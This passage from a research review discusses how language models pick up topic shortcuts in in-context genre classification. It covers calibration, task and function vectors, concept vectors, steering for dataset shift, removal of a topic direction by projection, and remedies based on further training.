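Calibration could still recover part of a loss across domains if a shortcut makes the model overuse one class. For example, if the reviews in the demonstrations are about novels and the news items are about oil, the model might label most texts on entertainment as reviews. The genre prompts had five test texts per class, so a model that puts eight of the ten in one class can get at most seven right. If genre still affects how the model ranks the texts, moving the threshold would help. Counting how often each model chose each class would reveal any such imbalance.

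Another approach does not use the label probabilities. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) proposes hidden calibration, which averages the model's activations for each class and assigns a new text to the class with the nearest average. But if the labelled texts were travel reviews and political news, these averages would differ in topic as well as genre, so the method could still classify new texts by topic instead of genre.

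### Task vectors and function vectors

Models seem to condense simple demonstrations into a single vector. Hendel, Geva and Globerson gave models demonstrations such as "France → Paris", followed by a dummy question (*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, 2023). They recorded the activation at the final arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on a new question without demonstrations and replaced its activation at the arrow with the recorded one. On 18 simple tasks, this preserved about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning.

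The vector could even override demonstrations of another task. In one test, the demonstrations showed verbs being changed to the past tense, but the inserted vector came from examples of the "-ing" form. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, instead looked for the attention heads responsible. They shuffled the labels in the demonstrations so that the model could no longer infer the task. They then restored one head's usual output at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. A function vector v is the sum of the average outputs of the most influential heads. Steering adds it to an activation h:

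h′ = h + αv

where α controls the strength. Without demonstrations, adding function vectors raised the accuracy of Llama 2 70B on six word tasks from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer with ten demonstrations.

*Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) describes in-context vectors as the average or main direction of the differences in activations between positive and negative demonstrations of a behaviour.

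A vector that summarises the demonstrations could also contain their shortcut. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations. If so, a vector made from travel reviews might carry information about travel as well as reviews.

### Vectors applied in a different setting

Function vectors carry surface information about format and language. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted them from prompts that demonstrated the same relation, such as a word and its opposite, in different forms. Vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice prompts.

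They also identified "concept vectors", built from heads whose outputs are similar for the same relation regardless of format. To compare the two kinds of vector, they gave Llama 3.1 70B an English prompt that mixed opposites with translations into French, and asked about "salty". The table shows which output gained the most probability, in percentage points, after they added a vector for opposites.

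| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English prompts | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended French prompts | "su", the start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| English multiple-choice prompts | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Concept vectors transferred better between formats, but they had little effect unless the prompt already demonstrated the relation. The five highest-ranked heads for each kind of vector did not overlap in any of the four models tested. A model can therefore represent a relation independently of format but still rely on heads that are more tied to format to produce its answer. Something similar might happen with topic, but these experiments varied only format and language and used single words rather than whole texts.

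Other attempts to use vectors in new settings have worked less well. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) tested contrastive steering vectors on 540 questions unlike the ones used to create them, and found no obvious effect. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors did not work on Gemma 3 without demonstrations.

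Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bifrost*, tried to correct for a change of dataset directly. Their method keeps the demonstrations in the prompt and adds

α × (activation for the test question − average activation for the source examples)

to the model's activations. This moves them away from the source and towards the test question. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K arithmetic problems that three Llama models solved with algebra problems from another dataset, AQUA, as demonstrations.

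| Model size | No demonstrations | Demonstrations from AQUA | AQUA with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 42.2 | 23.8 | 44.7 |
| 3 billion | 70.2 | 62.5 | 81.4 |
| 8 billion | 74.7 | 80.8 | 90.2 |

For the smallest model, steering mostly undid the harm from the demonstrations. With steering, the two larger models scored well above their results without demonstrations. But the gain may not come from adapting the demonstrations to the new task. In a separate test on GSM8K, removing the demonstrations from the prompt while keeping the steering lowered the score only from 85.0% to 84.3%. Tran and colleagues also chose α from four values, which would inflate the results if they used the test questions to choose it.

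The two datasets contain different kinds of problems, and the comparison includes no demonstrations from GSM8K, so it doesn't measure the out-of-domain gap. Steering research from 2025 and 2026 does not appear to include a test that changes only the topic of the demonstrations.

### Removing a topic direction

Steering could test whether a model relies on topic by removing topic from its activations. If a unit vector u points in the direction that represents a topic, the operation is

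h′ = h − (h·u)u

For example, if h = (3, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then h·u = 2.6 and h′ = (1.44, −1.08). The new activation has no component along u, and the part perpendicular to u stays the same.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes one way to find u, the difference-in-means method. An experimenter could average a model's activations for travel texts and for history texts, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one. Both sets would need the same mix of genres. If most of the travel texts were reviews, u would encode genre as well as topic, and removing u would also remove genre information that the model needs.

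The experimenter would then run the genre test with on-topic and off-topic demonstrations, before and after removing the topic direction. Covering many topics would require removing several directions. Removing random directions as well would show whether any disturbance of this size has the same effect. The experimenter would also need to check that a simple classifier can no longer recognise the topic from the activations, because otherwise an unchanged gap might only mean that the removal had failed. The method requires access to activations, so it would need open models rather than GPT-4o or Claude.

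A narrower gap would support the surface-feature explanation but would not rule out distance as the cause. Removing topic would make a health review look more like an album review, which would also help a model that gives more weight to demonstrations resembling the test text. The experimenter could separate these effects with the two untested sets of off-topic demonstrations, one with a single topic and one with a different topic for each class. If removing topic helped equally with both sets, distance would be the likely cause. Strong evidence for a shortcut would be an improvement only when each class had its own topic.

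### Changing the model through training

Further training could teach a model to look for more useful features in demonstrations. Concept-aware training, which Štefánik and colleagues described in 2024, uses training prompts whose demonstrations share a reasoning concept with the question. To teach genre, a developer could build prompts in which the demonstrations are reviews and news items about the same subjects and the test text is about a different one. Classifying by topic would then fail during training. How well the trained model would do on new tasks is hard to predict. Wang and colleagues compared two training methods on Qwen3 4B and found that one improved performance on unfamiliar tasks while the other considerably reduced it.

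A smaller intervention is to train on a few examples of the task itself. *Beyond Performance* (2024) tests this as a remedy for label preferences by training a small add-on to Llama 2 on 16 labelled examples. If those examples came from the same domain as the demonstrations, the add-on could learn the same topic shortcut.
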